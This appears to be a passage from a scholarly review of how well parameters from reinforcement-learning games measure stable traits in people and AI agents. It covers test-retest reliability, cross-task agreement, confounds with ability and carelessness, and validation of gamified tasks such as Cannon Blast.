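Joint fitting estimates the correlation between sessions along with the players' parameters. Suppose players' true learning rates correlate at 0.8 between sessions, and half the variance in each session's estimates is error. Correlating the estimates would give about 0.4. A joint model accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate, so it can recover a correlation near 0.8.

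Waltmann and colleagues tested whether joint fitting artificially raises reliability estimates. They simulated choices from people whose tendencies correlated between sessions at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Simple averages and separate fits substantially underestimated these correlations. Individual scores from a joint fit moderately overestimated them, because the fit had pulled each person's two scores towards each other. Reliability calculated from the joint model's variances had no obvious bias. In the real data, reliability calculated this way was 0.71 for perseveration.

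I think the higher figures are therefore right, but they answer a different question.

They estimate how stable the underlying tendency is across a group, not how accurately one session measures one player. Someone assessing a single patient or AI agent after one game has neither a second session nor a group to draw on. Waltmann and colleagues consider this the most difficult case. They suggest first collecting a large reference sample and using it to inform the estimates for each new individual, as test developers already do for other psychological tests.

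The same kind of model tends to fit best across different reversal tasks. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, tested 150 people and found that the model that best fit their data was also the best fit for Waltmann and colleagues' data. In that model, players also update the value of the option they didn't choose, which makes sense when only one of the two options can be the better one. But even when the same model fits two tasks best, people can rank differently on its parameters in each task.

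### Five tasks and 548 people

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, put several links of the validation chain to the test in one sample. They recruited 548 people in the UK, aged 18 to 80, who filled in mental health questionnaires and did five tasks online:

- a bandit task with four doors, whose chances of winning and losing drifted over 200 trials
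- an effort task, in which people accepted or refused offers of points for sorting digits into odd and even
- an exploration task with slot machines that paid either fixed or variable amounts
- a gambling task, with choices between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble
- a reward-bias task, in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and one answer paid more often than the other

For each task, Pike and colleagues fitted five models hierarchically and kept the best. After two weeks, 115 of the participants did everything again.

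Parameter recovery was mostly excellent, with correlations above 0.75 between true and recovered values. The main exception was reward sensitivity in the reward-bias task, at 0.46. Retest reliability averaged 0.426 when Pike and colleagues estimated each session separately and 0.635 when they fitted the two sessions jointly, so their summary, "good-to-excellent", fits only the joint figures. Three of the four reward-bias parameters had a reliability of about zero by every method, which is some reassurance that joint fitting doesn't create reliability where there is none.

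The parameters were also about as reliable as simpler measures from logistic regression, so fitting a learning model didn't make the scores steadier, though it may explain more about a player.

Agreement between tasks was much worse. Parameters that should have measured similar things were mostly unrelated, except for some that resembled inverse temperature. The strongest correlation among these, between the bandit and exploration tasks, was −0.227, which is negative only because the exploration parameter runs in the opposite direction. Fitting the two tasks jointly raised its size to 0.345, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.26 to 0.43. Measurement error had hidden some of the agreement, but the correlation was still modest after joint fitting.

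The study was limited in what it could show about learning rates, as Pike and colleagues acknowledge. Only the bandit and reward-bias models had a learning rate, and the instructions for the reward-bias task told people which answer was rewarded more often so that they wouldn't need to learn it. Because that task also had poor reliability, its learning rate might have failed to correlate with anything.

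They also looked for groups of parameters that varied together. An exploratory analysis of the first session found one group resembling inverse temperature but none resembling learning rate. In the retest data, grouping the parameters by task fitted better than this grouping, although neither fitted well by the usual standards. The pattern resembles Anderson's results for hunger and thirst in the activity wheel.

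Links to symptoms were weak. People with more anxiety and low mood were slightly less sensitive to reward in the effort task (a correlation of −0.098), but scores on a standard depression questionnaire were not significantly related to reward sensitivity. A similar correlation between low motivation and sensitivity to reward in the reward-bias task nearly disappeared in a joint model. None of the exploratory correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

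Unreliable measurement can't account for much of the weakness of the correlations between task parameters and questionnaire scores. With a parameter reliability of 0.426 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a true one of about 0.17. Pike and colleagues suggest that the difference in timescale may also matter, since questionnaires ask about weeks or a lifetime while a task takes half an hour at most. They also suggest that a study of patients might find stronger correlations, because few people in a general sample have severe symptoms.

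### Three learning rates for the same person

*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test of learning rates. In the study, 291 people aged 8 to 30 each played three games in one session. The researchers had planned to combine the games to study how learning develops in adolescence, but the games gave contradictory results, so they made the contradiction the subject of the study.

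In the butterfly game, each of four butterflies preferred one of two flowers, and choosing the preferred flower earned a reward 70 per cent of the time. In the box game, one of two boxes held a gold coin 75 per cent of the time and the other never did, and the boxes switched roles without warning. In the button game, players learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures, and the feedback was always accurate.

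| Game | Mean learning rate for gains | Mean learning rate for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Butterflies | 0.22 | fixed at 0 |
| Boxes | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Learning rates for gains differ between the butterflies and boxes games by about five times the spread among people within either game, so a person's learning rate would depend far more on which game they played than on individual differences.

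Age trends also differed between games. In the button game, learning from losses became faster from childhood to early adulthood. In the box game, it slowed until about the age of 13 to 15 and then sped up again. A researcher who used only one of these games could have reported its trend as the general way children's learning develops. Learning from gains was more consistent, rising with age and levelling off in all three games, while choice noise (roughly the reverse of inverse temperature) fell.

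People could still have ranked in the same order on a parameter from one game to another. Eckstein and colleagues tested this by predicting each parameter in one game from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship.

| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
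| Learning rate for gains | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate for losses | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Only the four positive coefficients for choice noise and learning from gains that involved the butterfly game were statistically significant. The butterfly game was more similar to each of the other games than they were to each other, so the little consistency across games was between the more similar ones.

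Eckstein and colleagues used all of the box game's parameters together to predict learning from gains in the butterfly game. The box game's learning rate for gains contributed almost nothing (0.004), while its persistence parameter contributed 0.23. This is close to the opposite of Campbell and Fiske's requirement that a measure correlate more strongly with other measures of the same trait than with measures of different traits.

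Noisy estimates can't fully explain these results. Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who used the same parameter values in every game, then fitted and analysed their choices exactly as they had the real players' choices. The simulated players' parameters in one game predicted those in another in every case, with no sign of opposite age trends. Real people's correlations were significantly lower for most parameters and pairs of games.

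The two exceptions were learning from gains in the butterflies and boxes tasks, and choice noise in the butterflies and buttons tasks, where people were not significantly below the simulated ceiling. This is limited support for a common trait. The age-adjusted coefficients were only 0.13 and 0.19, so the ceiling for these pairs may have been low or imprecise.

The simulation also couldn't detect errors in the models themselves, because its players followed the fitted models exactly. The models differed between games, and only the box game's had a persistence parameter. Toyama and colleagues found that leaving persistence out can halve estimated learning rates. This might explain some of the gap between the box game and the others, but probably not most of it, because half of the box game's 0.77 is still well above the other games' 0.22 and 0.07.

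Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, found a similar split between noise and learning rates in different games. They analysed 93 people aged 12 to 42 who had played a reversal task, a task that required either acting or holding back, and a task with two choices in a row. Choice noise after good outcomes in the holding-back task correlated at 0.43 to 0.52 with noise measures from the other two tasks. The learning rates correlated at −0.04 to −0.01.

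Those near-zero correlations alone don't rule out a general learning rate. With about 90 people, a correlation of −0.03 is compatible with a population correlation of up to about 0.18. If the estimated learning rates had a reliability of only 0.25, which is within the range Toyama and colleagues found, even a correlation of 0.7 between the underlying learning rates would appear as about 0.18. The case against a general learning rate rests more on Eckstein and colleagues' larger sample and simulated ceiling.

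### Should different games give the same parameters?

A defender of the trait reading can reply that learning rates should differ between games, because people learn faster when the world changes faster. Scholz and colleagues suggest that differences in learning rates between tasks may reflect necessary adaptation, and Eckstein and colleagues explain most of their results in the same way.

In the box game, the wrong box never held a coin, so a single coin proved which box was right until the next switch, and a learning rate of 0.77 for gains makes sense. An empty box was weaker evidence, because the right box was also empty a quarter of the time. In the button game, a wrong answer ruled out that button for good. Eckstein and colleagues argue that good play therefore required slow learning from losses in the box game and fast learning from losses in the button game. Players changed in these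 directions as they got older, until their mid-teens.

The average learning rate for losses was much higher in the box game (0.62) than in the button game (0.03), the opposite of what the argument predicts. This is probably because the button game's model had a separate working-memory component, which could account for most of the fast learning and leave the learning rate to describe only slow, gradual learning. If so, the two learning rates describe different parts of how people learn, despite sharing a name.

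The reply also has to explain why people changed places. Leaving out measurement error, we can write person $i$'s parameter in game $t$ as

$$x_{it} = \mu_t + \theta_i + \delta_{it}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the level that the game draws from everyone, $\theta_i$ is the person's trait, and $\delta_{it}$ is whatever is peculiar to that person in that game. If games differed only in $\mu_t$, averages could vary as much as they liked and people would still keep exactly the same order. If $\delta$ varies equally in both games and independently between them, the correlation between games is the trait's share of the differences between people, $\sigma_\theta^2/(\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\delta^2)$. By this reckoning, the trait accounts for about a third of the differences in Pike and colleagues' best-matched pair of tasks. For learning rates in the box and button games, there is no sign of it at all.

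A better version of the reply is that the trait is how a player adjusts its learning rate to the game. Suppose one player has a learning rate of 0.8 in a fast-changing game and 0.1 in a stable one, while another has 0.4 in both. The first player ranks higher in the fast-changing game and lower in the stable one, even though it responds to change in a consistent way. With enough players like these, the correlation between games could be negative. The coefficient for learning from losses is negative (−0.12), but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058) and is weak evidence.

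A tendency to adjust one's learning rate to the game would be an adaptive disposition, and one learning rate from one game can't measure it. Researchers would have to vary a single feature of a game, such as how often the better option changes, and record how far each player's learning rate moves. They would then have to repeat the procedure to see whether the size of that movement is stable. Eckstein and colleagues propose something close to the first step, a large set of learning games that covers every combination of task features, all played by the same people. Until someone completes both steps, "people adapt" is a reasonable explanation of why learning rates differ, but not evidence that learning rates measure a trait.

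Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". There is somewhat better evidence that choice noise is a general characteristic, at least between similar tasks. Persistence remains largely untested across tasks, because none of Pike and colleagues' winning models had a persistence parameter and only one of Eckstein and colleagues' did. The retest results give some reason to expect that a person who perseveres with a losing card this week will do so again next week with the same kind of cards, but no reason yet to expect that person to persevere at anything else.

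## Do parameters measure anything beyond general performance?

Choice noise agreed better between games than other parameters did, but it is also the parameter most closely tied to how well someone plays. In most bandit tasks, a player who follows the estimated values more strictly earns more. Attentive or able people could therefore show low choice noise in every game even if their style of choosing differed from game to game. In Eckstein and colleagues' three games, players differed mainly in how engaged they were. General ability could also explain agreement between games in AI models, since models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.

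Psychologists have mistaken ability for style before. Since the 1940s, theories of cognitive style have distinguished analytic thinkers from intuitive ones and treated neither as better. But in a standard test of this style, people look for a simple shape hidden in a complex pattern, and a high score counts as analytic, so anyone who is inattentive or bad at spatial puzzles is classed as intuitive. Cuneo, Antonietti and Mohr (2018), in *Unkept promises of cognitive styles*, analysed 107 students' scores on this test, an intelligence test and a questionnaire about the same style. They found that the hidden-shape test correlated 0.35 with the intelligence test and only 0.10 with the questionnaire, and concluded that researchers should stop using such tests to measure style.

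### Careless players

Careless participants can create a false link between a parameter and a trait. Most people in the general population report few psychiatric symptoms, so people who answer a symptom questionnaire at random get unusually high scores. If they also choose at random in a bandit task, symptoms will seem to be correlated with noisy choice.

A few careless participants are enough to produce a correlation between symptoms and inverse temperature. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 questions scored from 0 to 3. Attentive participants' total scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 7, while careless participants answer at random and average 30. Attentive participants' inverse temperatures average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, while careless participants' are 0. If 5 per cent of the sample is careless, symptoms and inverse temperature will correlate at about −0.26, even if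 they are unrelated among everyone else.

*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this problem in two online samples totalling 779 people. Larger samples made false positives more common, because they make even a spurious correlation statistically significant. Excluding people whose survey answers looked careless removed the false correlations, but excluding people only for poor task performance worked less well. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) suspect a similar cause behind many reported links between psychiatric traits and people's confidence in their answers (*Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*).

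### Three bandits and three memory tests

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested whether exploration parameters measure something other than ability. Exploration means trying options that don't currently look best, for example to learn more about them. Of 357 people who took part online, 236 passed the checks for attention and above-chance performance, and 175 passed them again six weeks later. In each session, they filled in five questionnaires on curiosity, openness, anxiety, depression and mood, and played three bandit tasks:

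- the Horizon task, in which players made four choices dictated by the game between two slot machines, then either one free choice or six
- the two-armed bandit, with 30 rounds of ten choices, in which the average payout of one machine, both or neither drifted
- the restless bandit, with 200 choices between four machines whose average payouts all drifted

They also took three tests of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In one test, they had to remember letters while checking sums.

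The models had two main parameters. "Value-guided exploration" is the weight a player gives to differences in estimated value. In the restless bandit, this is the inverse temperature. The name is confusing because a high weight means choosing the better-looking machine more consistently. "Directed exploration" is the weight given to uncertainty, and is positive for players who seek out machines they know less about. The two-armed bandit's model also had a parameter for "random exploration", which describes how much noisier choices become as total uncertainty grows.

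Parameter recovery was reasonable, though worst in the Horizon task. But in the two-armed bandit, the recovered parameters for value-guided and random exploration correlated at −0.79. The first multiplies the difference in value between the machines, and the second multiplies that difference divided by the total uncertainty. These two quantities were so highly correlated (0.83 to 0.94 on average) that raising one parameter and lowering the other had little effect on the model's predictions. In the first session, the average estimate of value-guided exploration was about zero because the random exploration parameter had captured the effect of value on choices.

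The Horizon task had a different problem. Its parameters are differences between rounds with six free choices and rounds with one. Subtracting two similar scores removes much of what distinguishes people but keeps the errors in both. If two scores have equal variance, each has a reliability of 0.7, and they correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The Horizon parameters had retest reliabilities of 0.11 and 0.30, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the same two parameters in the other tasks.

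Agreement between tasks was poor. Value-guided exploration correlated at −0.17 between the restless and two-armed bandits. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between those two tasks, but their correlations with the Horizon task were only 0.12 and 0.17.

The plain switch rate did better, with retest reliabilities of 0.56 to 0.69. Its correlations between tasks were 0.36 to 0.49, about as high as those between the memory tests. It is a steadier score, but it may not measure exploration. Good players may switch less because they find the better machine sooner, so ability alone could explain the correlations between tasks.

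Witte and colleagues then simplified the models by dropping random exploration from the two-armed bandit and using only the six-choice rounds of the Horizon task. For each remaining parameter, they estimated a common factor to capture what the three tasks' versions of that parameter share. The table shows how strongly each task's parameter correlated with its factor in the first session.

| Task | Value-guided factor | Directed factor |
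|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Restless bandit | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Multiplying two tasks' figures in the same column gives the implied correlation between those tasks. For value-guided exploration, these correlations are now between 0.32 and 0.42, and the factor correlated at 0.78 between sessions. The directed factor is much less convincing because it mostly reflects the restless bandit. A model with both factors gave a usable solution only in the second session, where it fitted far better than a model with one general exploration factor.

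The value-guided factor correlated 0.37 with working memory, and the directed factor 0.16. Neither correlated significantly with self-reported curiosity or openness (−0.13 to 0.15). Value-guided exploration does poorly by Campbell and Fiske's standard because it correlated more strongly with memory tests than with other measures of exploration. Witte and colleagues describe both factors as highly correlated with memory and question whether the factors add anything to measures of performance.

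That description seems too strong. Memory accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between people on the value-guided factor (a correlation of 0.37) and less than 3 per cent on the directed factor (0.16). Memory also doesn't explain why the two factors correlated at 0.64, since holding it constant lowers that figure only to 0.63. The factors could still reflect another kind of general performance, such as effort, that memory tests only partly measure.

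Even a modest overlap with memory can produce misleading results in psychiatric research. People with more anxiety and depression tended to have lower working memory (a correlation of −0.24), and working memory correlated with value-guided exploration at 0.37. Through memory alone, anxiety and depression would therefore correlate with value-guided exploration at about −0.09 (−0.24 × 0.37), which is almost as large as the link that Pike and colleagues found between low mood and sensitivity to reward.

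### Decision acuity

In a larger study, *Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity*, Moutoussis, Garzón and colleagues (2021) tested whether a common factor underlies people's decision-making abilities. They gave seven decision tasks to 830 people aged 14 to 24 and extracted 32 measures, many of them model parameters. They found four factors, but only one, which they called decision acuity, spanned several tasks. They had expected separate factors for sensitivity to gains and losses, planning, risk-taking and social judgement. People who scored high on decision acuity chose less noisily, learned and reacted faster, and were more willing to wait for larger rewards.

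Decision acuity scores taken about 18 months apart correlated 0.68, making decision acuity more stable than most single parameters. But it is an ability, and it correlated 0.50 with the points people won across the tasks. A high learning rate in one of these tasks may partly reflect better decision-making in general.

Moutoussis and colleagues consider acuity distinct from IQ. They estimate the correlation between the two at 0.76, below a conventional limit of 0.85 for calling two measures distinct. That limit is lenient, since measures correlated at 0.76 share more than half their variance. Acuity also predicted winnings independently of IQ, whereas IQ predicted them only through what it shared with acuity. This is better evidence, but the same tasks supplied both the acuity scores and the winnings, which gave acuity an advantage as a predictor.

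For 22 of the 32 measures, more than 80 per cent of the variance was unrelated to any of the four factors. General ability therefore can't account for most of the variance in these parameters, but much of the rest could be measurement error or specific to one task.

*Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2020) analysed ten decision measures from 115 people and found separate "Learning" and "Persistence" factors. The Learning factor included learning from reward and punishment in reversal tasks. The Persistence factor was based on two conditions of one task, so it may reflect that task as much as the trait.

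### Contamination or part of learning?

A parameter can overlap with ability because the process it measures depends on that ability. People learning the values of several slot machines have to remember what each one paid, so a learning parameter unrelated to memory would be suspicious. Witte and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed less value-guided exploration when they had to do a second task at the same time, which suggests that memory load directly changes the parameter.

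The experiment doesn't settle whether the overlap is contamination, because that depends on what the parameter is meant to measure. Memory is a legitimate cause of high scores if the parameter is meant to measure how consistently people act on what they have learned. But if it is meant to measure willingness to try unfamiliar options, memory contaminates it, because a player who forgets the payouts will appear to be exploring.

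Researchers could test whether forgetting drives the scores by showing players a record of past payouts. The original Horizon task did so, but Witte and colleagues left the record out to make the task more like the other two. If forgetting does drive the scores, showing the record should weaken their correlation with memory and change how players rank. A preference for unfamiliar options should largely persist even when players can see the record. Language models can usually see such a record as they play, although they may still use it badly.

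Some measures of exploration may depend little on working memory. *Individual differences in exploration and persistence* (2018) found that four exploration measures split into two factors, one that correlated 0.51 with working memory and one that had no significant correlation with it. Researchers therefore have to check each measure for overlap with working memory.

### Making the same tendency help and hurt

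A stronger test uses two games in which the same tendency has opposite effects on the score. To test persistence, the better option could stay the same throughout one game, so that repeating choices usually helps, and change often in the other, so that repeating choices hurts. A persistent player should repeat choices more than others do in both games, scoring higher in the first and lower in the second. A skilled player should repeat choices only where doing so helps.

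Suppose a high parameter pays in game A and a low one pays in game B. Ignoring measurement error, and the average level that each game draws from everyone, a player's parameters are

$$x_A = s + k, \qquad x_B = s - k$$

where $s$ is the player's style and $k$ is how far the player moves towards what pays. The average of the two parameters is $s$, and half their difference is $k$. If style and skill are unrelated, the correlation between the games is

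$$\frac{\sigma_s^2 - \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_k$ are their spreads among players. The correlation is positive if players differ more in style, and negative if they differ more in skill.

Carelessness can still look like style, because a player who chooses at random has a persistence near zero in both games. Earnings reveal the difference:

| Main difference between players | Parameters in the two games | Earnings in the two games |
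|---|---|---|
| Style | Positive correlation | Negative correlation |
| Skill | Negative correlation | Positive correlation |
| Carelessness | Positive correlation | Positive correlation |

Learning from losses is a good candidate for such a test. Simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) show that agents with low learning rates for losses tend to earn more when the odds are stable, while those with high rates tend to earn more when the odds change. Eckstein and colleagues' box and button games come close to being such a test, though they weren't designed as one. Learning rates for losses in the two games were slightly negatively related, which is weak evidence that they reflect skill.

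The test cannot distinguish skill from a disposition to adjust to circumstances. Either would appear as $k$, because adjusting helps in both games. To separate them, researchers would need a third game in which adjusting is a mistake, such as one where the odds seem to change but never do.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built a set of 360 questions for AI models on a similar principle. The accompanying text answered only half of the questions, so a tendency to answer regardless helps on the answerable questions and hurts on the others. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. Adding a rating for this tendency raised the classifier's average accuracy score for neutrally prompted models from 0.673 to 0.689, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, perhaps because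 some of the 18 abilities, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, already covered part of the tendency.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* applies the principle to 28 tendencies, though persistence isn't one of them. For each tendency, half the questions penalise too much of it and half penalise too little. Every question includes an option that is wrong for an unrelated reason, so an agent that often picks such options probably lacks ability or attention. A language model rated the questions without seeing their intended ranges. It matched both ends of the range exactly for only 30.5 per cent of questions, but came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The paper doesn't estimate these tendencies in any AI system.

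Choice noise is much harder to test this way. In Witte and colleagues' simulations, agents that followed their estimated values more strictly earned more in all three bandits, until the benefit levelled off. Consistent choice doesn't reduce earnings enough in any of these games to distinguish a consistent style from good play.

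## How games for people are checked against established effects

Researchers can also check a new game against what older tasks have found. If a group of people reliably scores low on a trait in laboratory tasks, the same group should score low on a game meant to measure that trait. This check relies on an effect that researchers already accept, rather than on an outside standard of correctness, so it can mislead them if the effect is not real. The most thoroughly studied example is the finding that more compulsive people do less model-based planning.

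Model-based planning means choosing an action by working out where it is likely to lead and what that outcome is currently worth. A model-free player repeats whatever was rewarded last time. The two-step task distinguishes these strategies. A player first picks one of two patterns. The left one leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and an orange screen 30 per cent of the time, and the right one does the reverse. On the second screen, the player picks again, and each option has its own slowly drifting chance of giving a coin. Suppose the left pattern leads, unusually, to the orange screen, and the player wins a coin. A model-free player picks left again, while a planner switches to the right because that pattern usually leads to the orange screen.

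The planning score comes from a regression that predicts whether the player repeats the first choice:

$$\text{log-odds of repeating} = b_0 + b_R R + b_T T + b_{RT}\,RT$$

Here $R$ is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is 1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. The planning score is $b_{RT}$ and the model-free score is $b_R$. The intercept $b_0$ measures a general tendency to repeat choices, so it is closely related to the persistence parameter.

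Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, gave the task to 548 people online. Planning was 14 per cent weaker for each standard deviation increase in symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which was barely significant (p = 0.049). In a second sample of 1,413 people, planning was weaker in those with more symptoms of OCD, eating disorders, alcohol addiction or impulsivity, but not in those with more depression, anxiety or apathy. A factor analysis grouped all the questionnaire items into three factors. Only one, "compulsive behavior and intrusive thought", predicted weaker planning, which was 17 per cent weaker for each standard deviation increase in that factor. These analyses controlled for age, gender and IQ.

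### A diamond-shooting game

Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, turned the two-step task into a phone game called Cannon Blast. The player aims a cannon at a diamond and chooses which of two containers will supply the ball. One container holds eight purple balls and two pink ones, and the other holds the reverse, so players can see the transition odds instead of learning them. Some balls explode as they leave the cannon, and each colour's chance of working drifts over time. A working ball counts as the reward, whether or not it hits the diamond. Players had 100 shots at an easy level, then 100 at a harder one.

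First, 57 paid participants played both Cannon Blast and the original task. Their planning scores in the two tasks correlated at 0.40. Split-half reliability, here the correlation between scores from odd and even trials, was about 0.8 in both tasks, so correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only to about 0.5. The model-free score in Cannon Blast also correlated with the planning score in the original task, which is a warning sign by Campbell and Fiske's standard.

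Donegan and colleagues then released the game to the public in a free app. They kept 5,005 of 7,466 players, dropping mainly people who had quit early, along with those who had chosen the same container on more than 95 per cent of trials. From the regression for these players, the average chance of choosing the same container again was:

| Last ball | Worked | Exploded |
|---|---|---|
| Common colour for that container | 0.88 | 0.62 |
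| Rare colour for that container | 0.83 | 0.77 |

A purely model-free player would respond the same way to an explosion whatever the ball's colour. These players were much more willing to stay when the ball that exploded was the rare colour, as planners should be.

Split-half reliability was 0.65 in this larger group. For 423 people who played another 200 shots within a month, the retest reliability was 0.63.

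The game also reproduced the established correlates of planning. Older people, women and people with less education had lower planning scores. Among 1,451 players who completed the full questionnaires, the compulsivity factor predicted weaker planning, while the factors for anxious depression and social withdrawal did not. However, compulsivity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance in planning scores (a correlation of about −0.09). Scores averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.33, and were 0.03 lower for each additional standard deviation of compulsivity.

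### Changing the game

With so many players, Donegan and colleagues could compare different versions of the game. They changed the containers from an 80:20 mix of colours to 70:30, and randomly assigned players to one of two drifts in the balls' chances of working. In Drift A, both colours worked often and at similar rates. In Drift B, purple became steadily more likely to work than pink. The last column shows how much the planning score changed per standard deviation of compulsivity.

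| Version | Average planning score | Split-half reliability | Link with compulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 containers | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| 70:30 containers | 0.22 | 0.63 | −0.05 |
| Drift A | 0.28 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Drift B | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.01 (not significant) |

In both comparisons, the version in which people planned more on average did not show the link with compulsivity. Reliability barely differed between versions, so it doesn't explain this. Donegan and colleagues suggest that planning takes more effort with 70:30 containers, and that compulsive people may simplify a demanding task. The container comparison was not randomised, though. The 70:30 players came later, and the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender and education.

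The higher scores in Drift B may not reflect planning at all. Donegan and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which model-free players resemble planners when one outcome pays better than the other. In Drift B, purple balls worked 77 per cent of the time and pink ones 50 per cent. A planner tends to stay with the same container after a common ball works or a rare one explodes. A player who ignores every outcome and picks the mostly purple container 80 per cent of the time is also more likely to repeat its choice after those trials, because it is more likely than usual to have just used the purple container.

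If the balls worked at these average rates throughout, this player's planning score would be about 0.27, close to a typical real player's. In Drift A, where purple worked 85 per cent of the time and pink 75 per cent, the score would be about 0.13. An artefact of this size could explain the whole difference between the two drifts, and a preference for purple could be mistaken for planning.

Which version was better also depended on which known effect was used to judge it. The 70:30 containers brought out the link with compulsivity but eliminated the difference between men and women, which had been clear with the 80:20 containers. A researcher trying to reproduce the gender difference would have chosen the 80:20 version.

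Longer games didn't strengthen the link with compulsivity either. Among 716 people who played at least 300 trials, split-half reliability rose from 0.41 after 25 trials to 0.71 after 300, with most of the improvement in the first 125. If every trial measured the same thing, that increase should have strengthened the correlation with compulsivity by about 30 per cent (the square root of 0.71/0.41 is about 1.3). The link was already significant after 25 trials, and when Donegan and colleagues analysed each set of 25 trials separately, they found that it weakened as the game went on. Links with age and education became stronger with more trials, while the gender difference shrank.

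The original two-step task showed the reverse pattern. Donegan and colleagues reanalysed data from 1,413 people and found no link between compulsivity and planning in the first 50 trials, probably because players were still learning which image led where. In Cannon Blast, players could plan from the first shot.

### From the game to daily life

Lower scores in compulsive people would be more useful if they also predicted compulsive behaviour outside the game. In *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*, Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026) followed 179 people who cleaned or checked things compulsively, binge ate or kept checking their phones. Three times a day for six weeks, participants rated how much time they had spent on the compulsion and how strong their urges, anxiety and distressing thoughts had been. Compulsions correlated most strongly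 with urges, and only ratings of urges and attempts to resist predicted compulsions five hours later.

For 143 of these people, Teckentrup and colleagues also had planning scores from Cannon Blast. The scores had no significant relationship with time spent on compulsions (−0.06, with a standard error of 0.08) or with any other rating. The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small. The compulsivity questionnaire predicted daily compulsions with a coefficient of only 0.21. If planning is related to daily compulsions only through what the questionnaire measures, the expected correlation is about −0.09 × 0.21, or −0.02. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a correlation that small would take around 20,000 people.

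The null result is therefore weak evidence against the game. But a correlation of −0.02 would be useless for predicting what any one person does during the day, however large the study.

### Comparing games with their originals

Lee, Albertella and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel, Expert-Endorsed, Neurocognitive Digital Assessment Tool for Addictive Disorders*, relied more on direct comparison. Their battery, BrainPAC, turns five laboratory tasks into games. For four of them, the same people played the game and completed the original:

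| Game | Correlations with the original |
|---|---|
| Inflating a balloon for money before it bursts | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| Holding back a response when a signal appears | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Ignoring distractors that signal a large reward | 0.12 (not significant) to 0.44 |
| Choosing between smaller, nearer and larger, farther rewards | not significant for the main score |

Lee and colleagues also treat similar average scores as evidence that a game is valid, although averages can match when individual scores don't. In the distractor game, one score measured how well players adjusted when the reward signals swapped. Its averages in the two versions were statistically indistinguishable, but players' scores in one version correlated only 0.12 with their scores in the other.

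The 184 players of the fifth game, a two-step task about rescuing animals, didn't complete the original, so the evidence came from other correlations. People who reported more compulsive behaviour had lower planning scores (−0.30), a much stronger link than in Cannon Blast. But planning also correlated −0.26 with impulsive behaviour. The learning rate correlated −0.30 and −0.27 with the same two measures, and the inverse temperature 0.29 and 0.28. There is little reason to single out the link between planning and compulsivity, because every parameter was related about equally to both kinds of behaviour. The planning score had no significant correlation with a separate questionnaire on compulsive traits.

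Retest reliability is equally unclear. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that only the two-step game, of the five, lacked adequate reliability. But in their results, the balloon game's main score was unreliable, and the two-step game's learning rate had a reliability of 0.86. The two-step planning score was unreliable over three days, although only 43 people took the retest.

### When practice removes the effect

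An established effect can appear the first time people play a game and mostly disappear the second time. The Pavlovian go/no-go task measures a bias that makes most people tend to act when they might win something and hold back when they might lose something. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* uses a gamified version in which robots pass through a scanner. The player can press a key to repair a robot or leave it alone, and learns which response is right for each type. For some robots the right response wins points, and for others it avoids losing them. The bias helps when the player must act to win or hold back to avoid a loss, and hurts when the player must hold back to win or act to avoid a loss.

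In the first experiment, 103 people saw eight types of robot, 30 times each, and played again after 3, 14 and 28 days. In the first session, they showed the expected bias and chose correctly 85 per cent of the time. In later sessions, most chose almost perfectly, and the bias was at least halved. With so little bias left, the game could hardly rank people by it, and the average retest correlations for its two parameters were 0.40 and 0.47.

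Some players had apparently found a shortcut. Every set of four robots contained one of each kind, so once players knew which of the two winning robots needed repair, they knew that the other didn't. The redesigned game had 24 types of robot, each appearing only 8 to 12 times, in sets that no longer followed this pattern. Accuracy among 110 new players was 21 percentage points lower, the bias persisted across sessions, and the two retest correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.69. The redesign also changed the colours, symbols and timing, so removing the shortcut may not be the only reason for the improvement.

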